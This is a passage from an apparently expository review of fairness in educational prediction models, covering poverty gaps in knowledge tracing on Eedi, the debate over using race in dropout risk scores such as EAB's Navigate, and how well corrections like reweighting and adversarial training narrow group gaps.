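AKT was the most accurate model on Eedi by about four points and also had the largest poverty gap. Its gap was only 0.005 larger than DKT's, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both models made predictions for the same students, and when Dang and colleagues resampled those students 1,000 times, the 95% interval for the difference was 0.0025 to 0.0068. Retraining each model from three random starting points hardly changed its gap.

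The main difference between AKT and the other models is that it knows which question a student is about to face. Eedi has 27,613 questions but only 296 skills, so about 93 questions share each skill. DKT, DKVMN and SAKT see all of those as the same. AKT learns a difficulty for each one, an idea taken from the Rasch model in educational testing. In that model, a student of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

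$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

When Dang and colleagues removed only this component, AKT's AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766 and its poverty gap from 0.023 to 0.018, both about the same as DKT's. The Open University results fit this explanation. In that dataset, each assessment is its own skill, so a separate difficulty for each question adds no information, and AKT was no more accurate than the other models.

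In Dang and colleagues' results on Eedi, overall AUC rose by about 0.04 from DKT to AKT, while the gap between poorer and better-off students widened by 0.005. Unless nearly all the improvement went to students whose family income Eedi didn't record, AKT also predicted poorer students' answers considerably better than DKT did, though they gained slightly less than better-off students. These figures suggest a milder effect than the paper's conclusion that disadvantaged students bear part of the harm that comes with the extra accuracy. Dang and colleagues suggest returning to an older architecture as one response to a failed audit, but on Eedi that would narrow the gap by levelling down, making predictions worse for everyone.

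The ranking also depends on the measure. With a cutoff of 0.5, the gap in equalized odds was 0.089 for AKT and 0.090 to 0.092 for the other three models. The gap in statistical parity was 0.110 for AKT and 0.114 to 0.116 for the others. AKT, the most accurate model, was therefore very slightly the fairest by both measures. Dang and colleagues consider these measures too coarse to separate the models and prefer ABROCA because it covers every threshold.

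With the difficulty component, AKT's AUC was 1.7 points higher for children under 13 than for students aged 16 and over, but without it the younger group's AUC was 0.4 points lower. The component therefore didn't favor older or better-off students in general. Dang and colleagues suggest that groups may see different questions and that the difficulty values may capture some of this difference, but they didn't test it.

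Results from Duolingo, the language-learning app, don't show a consistent trade-off either. *Fair Knowledge Tracing in Second Language Acquisition* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares a deep network with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. It uses data from Spanish speakers learning English and English speakers learning Spanish or French, and compares learners in developed and developing countries.

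| Course | Trees, AUC | Deep network, AUC | Trees, country gap (ABROCA) | Deep network, country gap (ABROCA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Spanish | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| French | 0.851 | 0.855 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

On the English and Spanish courses, both models were less accurate for learners in developing countries, and the deep network had the smaller gap. On the French course, the deep network had the larger gap, but the French figures look unreliable. Its AUC there was 0.855 overall but between 0.713 and 0.729 for every subgroup, whether Tang and colleagues divided learners by country or by device. An overall AUC so far above every subgroup's is very unlikely, so there is probably a mistake.

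Tang and colleagues conclude that deep learning is more accurate and fairer. The evidence is weak, since the deep learning and tree models were almost equally accurate, and the trees were slightly ahead on the Spanish course. The researchers also didn't compare the country gaps with those expected by chance, a comparison Borchers and Baker showed to be essential for small ABROCAs.

The gaps between Duolingo's web and phone users were larger, at 0.020 to 0.041 on the English and Spanish courses. The deep network had the smaller gaps on the English course but the larger ones on the Spanish course. If web and phone users choose different lessons or get different kinds of exercises, some of the gap may come from the material rather than the model.

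### How much a gap of 0.02 matters

Dang and colleagues accept that gaps of about 0.02 are small, but argue that they matter because they are systematic, statistically significant, concentrated on protected groups and resistant to two standard corrections. These are good reasons to think the Eedi gap is real, but they don't show how much it affects a student. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model would order them correctly about two fewer times in a hundred for poorer students.

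Part of the gap may arise because AUC depends on how predictable a group's answers are as well as on how good the model is. A hypothetical model could give every student's exact chance of answering each question correctly and still have different AUCs for two groups. In the first group, half the answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance. In the second, the chances are 70% and 50%. Both groups get 60% of their answers right, and no model could make better predictions for either, but the AUC is 0.81 for the first group and 0.60 for the second.

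If better-off students on Eedi answer questions that vary more in difficulty, that alone will raise the AUC of predictions for them. A model that accounts for question difficulty would then improve predictions most for these students, and the gap would widen, as it did with AKT. The same explanation could apply to the under-13s if their questions vary more in difficulty. Comparing poorer and better-off students on identical sets of questions would test this explanation.

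The amount of practice could also matter, because a model has less data on a student with a short record. In *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich*, Zhang, Guo and Li divided 2,678 middle school students into ten groups by how many problems they had attempted. DKT's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 across the groups, and SAKT's from 0.48 to 0.62. These ranges are several times wider than the poverty gap on Eedi, but the whole dataset had only 10,877 answers, so chance probably explains much of the spread. On Eedi, poorer students in the test set averaged 148 answers each and better-off students 180. That difference seems too small to explain the whole gap, since the under-13s averaged only 128 and AKT predicted their answers better than those of the oldest students.

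The effect of a 0.02 gap on students depends on how the software uses the predictions, and Dang and colleagues deliberately make no claim about that. The simulation by Tschiatschek and colleagues showed that a small gap does not guarantee equal teaching. But a gap of 0.02 could also make no difference. If the model misorders answers mainly among students who are far from mastery, those errors will not change when students stop practicing.

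Finally, 71% of Eedi's students have no record of whether they are eligible for support, and these students answer fewer questions on average. In the test set, the 6,787 students with a record averaged about 172 answers each, while the other 17,000 averaged about 114. The poverty gap therefore describes Eedi's more active users. It could be wider or narrower among the rest, whose shorter answer histories give a model less data to predict from.

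## Whether models should use race, gender and income as inputs

Models that predict dropout or graduation often use race, gender and family income as inputs, unlike most knowledge tracing models. Developers disagree about whether to include them. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues report in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (2023) that the at-risk model in PowerSchool, a student-records system for American schools, included demographic inputs, while its competitor Infinite Campus left them out.

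### A risk score that included race

In March 2021 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported on Navigate, advising software that the education company EAB supplied to more than 500 American colleges. Navigate rates each student's risk of dropping out if they stay in the same major. Reporter Todd Feathers obtained risk data from four large public universities. *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), a summary by the site's editor, says that the software rated Black students at these universities as high risk at up to four times the rate of White students. Race was an input, and in some cases it was listed in the documents as a "high impact predictor".

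Advisers saw a label of high, moderate or low risk for each student. A feature called Major Explorer showed how the risk might fall if the student changed fields. Faculty members told Feathers that this encouraged them to steer high-risk students away from mathematics and science.

EAB replied that each university chooses its own inputs, and that it offers race as an option to expose disparities and prompt colleges to act on them. Three of the universities said they did not know exactly how the software weighed race. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reports that Texas A&M said it would take the scores off advisers' screens and asked EAB for new models without race. It also reports that the University of Houston changed nothing and that the University of Massachusetts Amherst would not say whether it had made changes, although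 one professor there said that some users seemed to have lost access to the scores.

Feathers showed that the universities used race and that the ratings were very unequal, but not that using race caused the inequality. The figures measure only statistical parity. EAB trained each college's model on that college's own past students, so if Black students had left certain majors more often, a model without race could also have rated more of them as high risk.

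### Why deleting a column may change little

Iris Palmer, who has studied such systems at the think tank New America, told The Markup that removing race as an input would not necessarily help. An algorithm can predict race from other data, such as a combination of ZIP code, high school and family income. Inputs that stand in for a characteristic are called proxies.

Suppose a college has two groups of 500 students, and 40% of group A and 20% of group B drop out. Most of group A (90%) live in the north of the city, and most of group B (90%) live in the south. Within each group, students from the north and south drop out at the same rate. A model that uses group membership predicts a 40% risk for everyone in group A and 20% for everyone in group B. If the college removes group membership from the inputs but keeps the postal code, the model predicts 38% for students in the north and 22% for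 students in the south.

With a cutoff of 30%, the first model flags all 500 students in group A and none in group B. The second flags 450 students in group A and 50 in group B, and the gap between the groups' average predictions narrows from 20 points to 13. It flags those 50 students in group B only because of who their neighbors are.

More generally, let $X$ stand for all the other inputs, $A$ for the student's group and $Y=1$ for dropping out. The best possible prediction without the group is an average of the predictions with it:

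$$P(Y=1\mid X)=\sum_a P(Y=1\mid X, A=a)\,P(A=a\mid X)$$

Each weight is the probability that a student with those inputs belongs to that group. Deleting the column therefore changes nothing if the other inputs fully determine the group, or if students with the same inputs face the same risk regardless of group.

Baker and colleagues want developers to remove proxies too, but to distinguish them from mediating variables. A proxy predicts dropout only because it is linked to the group, while a mediating variable is part of how group membership affects the outcome. For example, poverty can cause absences, which raise the risk of dropping out even for students who aren't poor. Baker and colleagues would keep absences as an input because a school can do something about them.

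In practice, demographic inputs are hard to separate from other inputs. Suspensions reflect students' behavior but also any racial bias in how administrators punish it. Baker and colleagues count ZIP code as a proxy for race and income, but Infinite Campus uses ZIP code averages even though it leaves demographics out.

### The case for leaving them out

Baker and colleagues object mainly on practical grounds, because an adviser can help a student attend more classes but can't change the student's race. Including race or homelessness can also hide the inputs that an adviser could act on. If homeless students miss more school, a model with both inputs may attribute to homelessness some of the risk it would otherwise attribute to absences. Even if the school then helps the student attend more, the part of the risk score that comes from homelessness or race stays the same.

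Baker and colleagues' second objection is that the model may learn other people's prejudice. They describe a 2013 study by Wolff and colleagues in which adding an unnamed demographic variable improved predictions of course grades. When asked at a conference, the researchers said the variable was race. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged group got lower course grades. Baker and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the instructors' biased grading, though exams or other work missing from the inputs might also explain the difference. If the grading was biased, telling those instructors that the students were at high risk would be more likely to confirm the instructors' beliefs than to help the students.

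The same inputs can harm students from advantaged groups. A wealthy White student who is failing courses and skipping classes may get a low risk score because most wealthy White students graduate.

Finally, racial categories are crude. In Seattle, nearly 40% of the students recorded as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home, so the label covers families with very different histories. Using race may also give small groups worse predictions, even when the model has no column for them. Suppose schools punish both Black and Native American students too harshly, but only Black students are numerous enough for the model to learn from their race. The model may then rely on race instead of disciplinary records, which makes its predictions worse for Native American students.

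Baker and colleagues would generally use demographic data to check models for fairness rather than as inputs. They allow exceptions where the stakes are low or the student makes the final choice. For example, software that recommends colleges could reasonably consider a student's family background if a college is unusually good at helping first-generation students graduate.

### The case for including them

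Students with the same grades can have different risks of dropping out. Suppose that among students with a B average, 30% of group A and 15% of group B will drop out, because students in group A more often have to work long hours. If the groups are the same size and the model uses only grades, it predicts a 22.5% risk for all of these students. A college that offers help to students with a predicted risk above 25% would then miss all the B-average students in group A. Something like this may have happened in Virginia, where models without race underestimated the risk for Black students.

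Baker and colleagues acknowledge a 2018 study by Kleinberg and others in which models that used race predicted college grades substantially better. But including race doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups. The models Gándara and colleagues tested used race and still wrongly predicted failure more often for Black graduates than for White ones.

Supporters also argue on moral grounds for including these attributes. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) write that deliberately leaving them out can be seen as a "colorblind" ideology that preserves existing inequality. Baker and colleagues reply that both including and excluding them carry risks. If a model uses only grades and suspensions, a principal may blame students for problems that discrimination caused. If it lists race as a reason for the risk, the principal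 may decide that the student's culture is the cause and that the school can do nothing.

How the software presents its scores could matter more than the inputs. According to Monash University, the learning analytics researcher Simon Buckingham Shum described two camps, one of which wants to include every relevant attribute and believes that considerate design can cancel the harm done by labels. Navigate gives reason to doubt that belief, because it showed advisers a risk label and then a list of less risky majors.

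### Experiments with and without the inputs

Yu and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of models with and without demographic inputs. They used records from a large American public university with 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 in fully online degrees. Their models used first-term records to predict which students would not return the following fall. One version had 58 inputs, and the other left out gender, first-generation status, high financial need and whether the student was neither White nor Asian. They trained both versions on earlier students and tested them on those who entered in fall 2018.

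| | Online, without the four | Online, with them | On campus, without the four | On campus, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 75.6% | 75.8% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Leavers identified | 67.1% | 67.3% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Stayers correctly left alone | 82.3% | 82.4% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the gaps between groups hardly changed. The on-campus models were not very good to begin with. The published figures imply that about 15% of the on-campus test students left, so predicting that everyone would stay would have been right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than the models were.

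Yu and colleagues found that removing the four attributes from the inputs made little difference, mainly because together they explained almost none of the variation in who dropped out. Proxies were a smaller part of the explanation, since the other inputs predicted a student's gender to some extent but gave little indication of the other three attributes. The attributes might matter more, they note, at a college where dropout rates differ more between groups.

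Including the attributes changed some students' places in the ranking by risk. On campus, first-generation students moved down by an average of 62 places out of 14,275, and other students moved up by 27. First-generation students left more often than others (17.9% against 13.5%), but the model without the attributes slightly exaggerated their risk compared with the model that had them. Yu and colleagues regard the change as a small gain in fairness and recommend including the attributes. However, if tutoring goes to the students ranked most at risk, the change would give first-generation students slightly less help.

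Yu and colleagues interpret this result as showing little harm in including the attributes, while Baker and colleagues think including them brings little benefit to weigh against the risks.

Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues (2023), in *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?*, also found that including these attributes only marginally affected accuracy and fairness. They used three years of dropout data from one program at an Australian university. They conclude that an attribute matters only if it is correlated with the outcome and the model relies on it.

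A model can rely on demographic inputs that don't improve its accuracy, though. *Investigating demographic features and their connection to performance, predictions, and fairness* (Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2024) compared models on four public datasets. Once the models had data on earlier marks or study activity, demographic inputs rarely improved accuracy. On Open University data, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.91 with or without them. But when demographic inputs were included, the models gave them between 8% and 32% of the total weight. When the researchers removed the demographic terms from a logistic regression already trained on the Open University data, its prediction changed for a third of the students. They didn't retrain the model, so this exaggerates the effect of leaving the inputs out from the start.

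Leaving out the sensitive inputs barely changed statistical parity on three of the datasets. On the fourth, which covered 480 students, mostly from Kuwait and Jordan, it brought the groups closer together. With one kind of model, the lowest group's rate of a given prediction averaged 42% of the highest group's rate with the inputs and 59% without them, which is still far from equal. Cheng and colleagues likewise warn that removing sensitive inputs may leave some bias behind, because other inputs are correlated with them. Their study had only 215 students, about 25 of whom were neither White nor Asian.

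These comparisons provide little evidence about models that have almost no academic records to use, such as those run before classes begin. Cohausz and colleagues note that demographic inputs seem to matter more in that situation. The comparisons also do not test Baker and colleagues' main arguments, because they measure predictions and not how advisers use them. To test those arguments, Baker and colleagues suggest recording advisers' decisions and reasons, and measuring advisers' racial attitudes before and after they use a system.

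### Balancing students by behavior

If demographic groups matter because their members study differently, a developer could use study habits as inputs directly. In *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2022) used only behavior, such as how regularly students worked or how they explored a game, to predict who would need help. They studied 191 students in a university linear algebra course and 264 middle school students playing a science game.

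The researchers sorted students into types by behavior and repeated records from some types in the training data so that the rarer ones counted for more. For comparison, they did the same with combinations of demographic characteristics. These are the gaps, in percentage points, between the shares of struggling students that the models missed in each group:

| Groups compared | No balancing | Balanced by demographics | Balanced by behavior |
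|---|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra, women and men | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Linear algebra, country of high school diploma | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Game, girls and boys | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Game, two schools | 16 | 5 | 10 |

Balancing the data by behavior narrowed all four gaps, but balancing by demographics narrowed three of them more. The effect of demographic balancing also depended on which characteristics were used. When Cock and colleagues balanced the linear algebra data by gender alone, the gap between countries grew from 16 points to 26.

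The improvements are probably overstated. Only about 80 of the linear algebra students failed, so a few of them could account for much of the change. The researchers also tried several ways of repeating records and reported the most successful one. They chose it by comparing the gaps by gender and by country or school, so even the behavioral method relied on demographic data for that choice. A college without such data could balance its students by behavior but could not choose the best version this way.

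### Checking for bias without the data

Cock and colleagues acknowledge that without demographic data nobody can confirm that their method has reduced bias against a particular group. The same is true of any model. Baker and colleagues point out that laws in some countries make it infeasible to systematically collect certain characteristics, such as race. Privacy rules meant to protect students can therefore prevent anyone from checking whether a model treats them unequally.

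Where the law allows it, a college can keep race out of the model and still store it for auditors. This would satisfy Baker and colleagues, but students must trust the college to keep the stored data out of the model. Deleting race from the records would prevent audits like Feathers's, which could compare Navigate's ratings of Black and White students only because the universities had recorded their race. Texas A&M would need the same records to find out whether a model without race had narrowed the gap.

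## Whether technical corrections reduce the differences

Leaving race or gender out of a model often changes little, so developers have also tried to correct models directly. They can change the training data, the training process or the finished predictions. Some studies found that a correction cut a gap by half, others found no change, and a few found that the gap widened.

### One method at each stage

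Reweighting acts on the training data. It gives each student's record a weight that depends on the student's group $g$ and outcome $y$:

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

The numerator is how common that combination would be if outcomes had nothing to do with group, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the earlier example of a college with two groups of 1,000 students, 400 students in group A and 200 in group B fail. The weights change how much each kind of student counts in training:

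| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing students | 400 × 0.75 = 300 | 200 × 1.5 = 300 |
| Passing students | 600 × 1.167 = 700 | 800 × 0.875 = 700 |

With the weights applied, both groups appear to have a failure rate of 30%, so the model is less likely to treat membership of group A, or a proxy for it, as a sign of risk. The weights add no new information about any student.

Adversarial training changes how a neural network learns. A second network, the adversary, guesses each student's group from the internal summary that the main model uses for its predictions. Training then adjusts the main model to make this quantity small:

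$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} - \lambda\,L_{\text{group}}$$

Each $L$ on the right is a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The main model therefore scores best when its predictions are accurate and the adversary's are poor. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the weight given to hiding the group.

After a model has scored students' risk of failing, a college can use a separate threshold for each group to decide whom to flag. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 catches 75% of failing students in group A but only 60% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.4 might raise its figure to 75%, but also wrongly flag more of its students. Of two students who both score 0.45, only the one in group B would then be flagged. Moving a threshold doesn't change a group's ROC curve, so this correction can't change AUC or ABROCA.

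*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* compares correcting the data, changing the training and changing the predictions. Developers can use corrected data with almost any model, but the correction may destroy patterns that legitimately predict the outcome. Changing the training usually gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Changing the predictions requires no retraining, so it is the main option for a college that bought its model from a vendor.

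### Grade prediction at Berkeley

In *Towards Equity and Algorithmic Fairness in Student Grade Prediction*, Jiang and Pardos used a recurrent network to predict whether undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, would earn a grade in the A range in each course. The data covered 82,309 students and 1.97 million course enrollments from 2012 to 2019, and 56% of the grades were in the A range. If a grade below that range counts as "at risk", the uncorrected model wrongly flagged 30% of the A-range grades earned by Latino students and 20% of those earned by White students. It also correctly flagged more of the Latino students' lower grades (81%, against 71% for White students).

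The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest of seven groups, in percentage points:

| Strategy | Wrongly flagged | Lower grades caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for race | 9.8 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| More weight for groups with low graduation rates | 10.0 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| Equal total weight for each group | 10.5 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Race added as an input | 11.7 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
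| Adversarial training | 9.5 | 8.8 | 1.5 |

Jiang and Pardos describe adversarial training, combined with weights that balance the grades, as "by far the fairest". It did best of the five methods on every measure, and accuracy fell only from 76.9% to 76.8%. But it reduced the gap between groups in wrong flags by only 0.3 points, from 9.8, and the gap in lower grades caught by 1.5 points, from 10.3. They report no uncertainty intervals, and retraining the same network might change the results by a similar amount.

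Equal weighting lowered accuracy for six of the seven groups, by up to 2.7 points, because Pacific Islanders, who made up only about 0.2% of students, received as much total weight as each other group. Accuracy for Pacific Islanders rose from 77.0% to 80.4%. Based on the published percentages, this gain amounts to five more correct predictions out of 148.

Weighting by graduation rate was meant instead to improve predictions for groups the university had served badly. For African American students, it slightly raised the share of lower grades correctly predicted, from 78.6% to 80.0%. Adding race as an input widened the gaps, but Yu and colleagues found that demographic inputs made almost no difference to dropout predictions at another university.

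All five models in the table already included a correction for the uneven spread of grades. Across the strategies tested, giving rarer grades more weight raised the share of lower grades identified from 73.1% to 74.9%, but wrong flags also rose, from 19.9% to 21.6%. The correction was not aimed at race, but it helped struggling students in every group.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in base rates. White, Asian and international students got A grades in 55% to 65% of their enrollments, and the other groups in 35% to 55%. Hiding race from the network doesn't remove that difference, because the network still predicts from earlier grades.

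### Balancing the number of men and women

Sha, Raković and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Class Balancing Techniques to Alleviate Algorithmic Bias for Predictive Tasks*, report much larger improvements. They tested 11 ways to balance the numbers of men and women in the training data. Some delete records from the larger group, while others, such as SMOTE, create artificial records for the smaller group by blending similar real records.

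| Task | Records | ABROCA before | Best ABROCA after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a forum post concerns course content | 3,703 | 0.068 | 0.055 |
| Predicting dropout from online courses in China | 180,785 | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| Predicting who passes at the Open University | 24,806 | 0.041 | 0.018 |

Eight of the 11 methods narrowed the gap in at least two tasks. Methods that added records often raised accuracy too, mainly by improving predictions for the gender that the original model had predicted less well. Sha and colleagues conclude that improving fairness need not reduce accuracy.

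No single method worked best everywhere, though. The one that reduced the dropout gap to 0.019 increased the forum gap from 0.068 to 0.084. The best results were selected from 11 attempts on the same test records, without significance tests. The forum test set had only about 740 records, and Borchers and Baker's simulations suggest that even a perfectly fair model would score around 0.035, so a fall of 0.013 could easily be due to chance.

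The dropout result is more convincing because it is based on about 36,000 test records and women made up only 31% of the data. The Open University result is harder to explain because the gap fell by more than half even though women were already 45% of those students, which left little for balancing to correct.

Balancing the training data did little or nothing to reduce bias in other studies. Delikoura and colleagues describe research on dropout prediction in which neither adding records for minority groups nor using separate models reduced the bias, and both could make it worse for some groups. In Virginia, when Bird and colleagues made Black students half of the training data, the course model's bias barely changed.

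### No change in knowledge tracing

Stinar and colleagues applied reweighting to BKT in their audit of weaker readers using MATHia, and it did not reduce the differences. In the 2021–22 data, the gap in predicted success went from 7.7 to 7.8 points, and the average odds difference went from 5.2 to 5.4. In the 2022–23 data, the results were the same to three decimal places. Reweighting also did not help on single skills, where differences were larger. The gap on the exponent skill was 26.2 points before reweighting and 26.3 after.

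They suggest that reweighting misses problems on particular skills because it balances the dataset as a whole, where BKT was only slightly unfair. Another explanation is that BKT has no input for reading ability, so it can't respond to the weights by treating weaker readers differently. It can only adjust four parameters that everyone shares. The data those parameters must fit look much the same after reweighting, because the weights even out the groups' success rates but leave the overall share of right answers unchanged, as in the college example.

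Dang and colleagues tried both reweighting and adversarial training on their four deep models. They aimed the corrections at the poverty gap on Eedi and at the gender gap at the Open University:

| Dataset and model | ABROCA (AUC), uncorrected | Reweighted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi, DKT | 0.018 (0.765) | 0.018 (0.764) | 0.018 (0.759) |
| Eedi, DKVMN | 0.018 (0.757) | 0.018 (0.756) | 0.018 (0.752) |
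| Eedi, SAKT | 0.018 (0.757) | 0.018 (0.756) | 0.019 (0.753) |
| Eedi, AKT | 0.023 (0.807) | 0.023 (0.806) | 0.023 (0.800) |
| Open University, DKT | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.838) |
| Open University, DKVMN | 0.018 (0.841) | 0.018 (0.841) | 0.018 (0.839) |
| Open University, SAKT | 0.015 (0.839) | 0.015 (0.839) | 0.017 (0.837) |
| Open University, AKT | 0.019 (0.839) | 0.020 (0.838) | 0.004 (0.711) |

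In 15 of the 16 attempts, ABROCA changed by no more than 0.0015. In the other, adversarial training of AKT on the Open University data reduced ABROCA to 0.004 but lowered AUC by 13 points. The reduction in ABROCA was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), because such an inaccurate model produces noisy ROC curves. Weaker versions, with $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 0.3, preserved AKT's accuracy but left ABROCA at 0.017 to 0.018.

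A faulty adversary could have produced the same null result, so the researchers checked it. At full strength, the adversary predicted a student's group no better than chance. At a tenth of that strength, it learned something about gender from DKT and SAKT, so it could learn from at least those models. However, a new adversary trained afterwards might still find traces of group membership that the original missed.

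If the adversary's result was accurate, the models' summaries contained little information about group, yet the gap remained, so it must come from something that hiding students' backgrounds would not fix. Dang and colleagues suggest noisier records or less data for some students, and the mix of questions that poorer students see may also contribute.

### Fairer scores from worse models

A correction can also narrow a gap by making the predictions much less accurate. In *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models*, Stinar and Bosch (2022) predicted who would pass Texas's state tests. They combined three kinds of model with four corrections and reported that fairness improved by 22% on average.

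The uncorrected models were already weak, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.62. After correction, the AUCs ranged from 0.38 to 0.53, and seven of the 12 combinations did worse than guessing. Reweighting, for example, reduced the gap between groups in a random forest's predicted pass rates from 62 points to 11, but it also lowered the model's AUC from 0.623 to 0.522. The gap shrank partly because the model could hardly distinguish students who passed from those who failed.

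Equalized odds post-processing switches some predictions so that error rates match across groups. In the Texas data, it widened the average gap in those rates for two of the three models, from 12 to 32 points in one case. Because the method is designed to narrow this gap, the result suggests a problem with the data or the setup. The records listed at most one characteristic per student, so a student might appear as female or as Asian but not as both.

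That format also caused the disparate impact remover, which alters inputs so that they reveal less about group membership, to move some students from the "female" category to the "Asian" one. Stinar and Bosch warn that distortions like this could result in help going to the wrong students.

Lin and Stinar (2026), in *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*, asked whether a correction has to distort the data a lot to work. They applied four methods to four datasets of 145 to 714 students and compared predictions for men and women. They measured distortion as the shift in each input's distribution, averaged across inputs. Reweighting and SMOTE distorted the data most, and the disparate impact remover distorted it least. How much a method distorted the data had no clear relation to how much fairer the model became.

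Reweighting worked well in two of the datasets. In the data from a mathematics course, the gap between men's and women's predicted pass rates fell from 27 points to 4, and AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.61. The actual pass rates differed by only 7 points, so the original model had exaggerated the difference. In a Portuguese language course, the gap fell from 9 points to 1 with no loss of accuracy.

Other results were erratic. On the smallest dataset, where each round of testing used about 29 students, roughly 12 of them women, SMOTE widened the gap from 3 points to 23 and reduced AUC from 0.77 to 0.51. In a physics course, the disparate impact remover raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.89, an implausible gain for a method that removes information. The averages also don't show which inputs changed, and an adviser would care whether a correction had altered a student's attendance record or something trivial.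 Lin and Stinar leave the question of which inputs changed to later work.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

McConvey and colleagues tested what a college can do when its contract with a vendor prevents it from changing the model. They trained their replica on about half of the 168,550 student records, used a quarter to calibrate it and set up the corrections, and tested on the remaining 42,138. They built separate models for domestic and international students, as the college did. "Success" meant completing a program within the permitted time, so a student who transferred to a university counted as a failure.

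The replica initially predicted success for 85.6% of international students and 70.4% of domestic students. The published error rates imply that about 84% of international students and 66% of domestic students succeeded. The predicted gap of 15 points was therefore slightly smaller than the actual gap of about 18 points, so it is not in itself evidence of bias against domestic students.

Calibration raised the predicted success rates to 91.6% and 75.6%, and the corrections started from these rates. In the table, "D" means domestic students and "I" means international students.

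| Correction | Flagged, D | Flagged, I | At-risk students missed, D | At-risk students missed, I | Successful students wrongly flagged, D | Successful students wrongly flagged, I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (calibrated model) | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% | 8% | 2% |
| GetFair | 21% | 8% | 50% | 56% | 5% | 2% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% | 8% | 2% |
| Reject option | 29% | 8% | 38% | 58% | 12% | 2% |
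| MBS | 24% | 9% | 44% | 55% | 8% | 2% |
| Bias mitigation | 24% | 4% | 44% | 77% | 8% | 1% |
| GBCP | 53% | 56% | 16% | 9% | 37% | 50% |

GetFair searches for one cutoff for all students that balances fairness and accuracy. It brought the groups' flag rates closer by flagging fewer domestic students, and so missed more of those who needed help. Decoupled classifiers adjust the scores separately for each group, which changed no predictions here. MBS switches predictions that seem to depend on group membership, and it changed only 76.

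When a student's predicted chance of success is between 40% and 60%, the reject option predicts success for anyone in the disadvantaged group and flags everyone else. Bias mitigation estimates how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then replaces the predictions that seem most affected. Both methods require the user to specify which group is disadvantaged, and the researchers always chose the smallest one.

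International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. Both methods therefore raised their predicted success rate further and widened the gap from 16 points to about 20. In an early warning system, students predicted to succeed get less help. Bias mitigation removed 706 international students from the at-risk list, and the error rates imply that about 580 of them went on to fail.

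McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, treating the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. The reject option now narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but it missed 50% of at-risk domestic students instead of 44%. Bias mitigation had no effect, because their version worked only on a numerical minority.

GBCP sets a separate cutoff for each group so that the same share of each is predicted to succeed. It came closest to parity by flagging about half of all students, but the college's advisers could contact only 8% to 25%. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 flagged students to reach in the first weeks of term.

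However, the researchers chose the 50% target themselves. With a target of about 82% predicted success, the college could have reached parity while flagging the same total number of students as the uncorrected model did. But this would have moved some 1,600 places on the list, and the help that came with them, from domestic students to international students, who failed about half as often.

The gender results include the clearest case of what the paper calls fairness theatre, in which a college's statistics look fairer but students are no better off. MBS almost eliminated the gap in wrong flags between men and women, but only by flagging far fewer people. The model then missed 84% of at-risk women, up from 56%, and 73% of at-risk men, up from 41%.

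The 42 students in the test data whose gender was recorded as unknown, including non-binary students, gained little from any method. The calibrated model wrongly flagged six of the 18 who succeeded (33%), compared with 3% of successful women and 7% of successful men. The reject option wrongly flagged five of the 18 but missed three more at-risk students in the group than the calibrated model did.

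The study covered one college and used a replica of the vendor's model, and McConvey and colleagues can't check whether the two make the same predictions. They also wrote their own versions of all six methods and adapted several. The mistake about group size is therefore a warning about how people set up corrections, and a college could avoid it by checking which group needed help.

### Why some studies find improvement

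Studies disagree partly because they use different measures. A correction can easily change how many students in each group the model flags, so studies of statistical parity, such as Hu and Rangwala's, tend to report success. Reducing ABROCA is harder, because a correction must improve the ranking of students in one group or worsen it in the other, and most corrections add no new information that could improve a ranking.

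The effect of a correction also depends on the task. Models of grades and dropout often have dozens of inputs, some of them proxies for race or gender, and a correction can reduce the model's reliance on those proxies. Knowledge tracing models mostly use right and wrong answers, so there is much less to adjust. That would explain why reweighting had no effect on BKT even on statistical parity, the kind of measure it usually improves.

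Sha and colleagues started with gaps about two to three times as large as those in the audit of deep models, which left more room for improvement. But a large gap does not guarantee improvement, since the 26-point gap on MATHia's exponent skill did not change.

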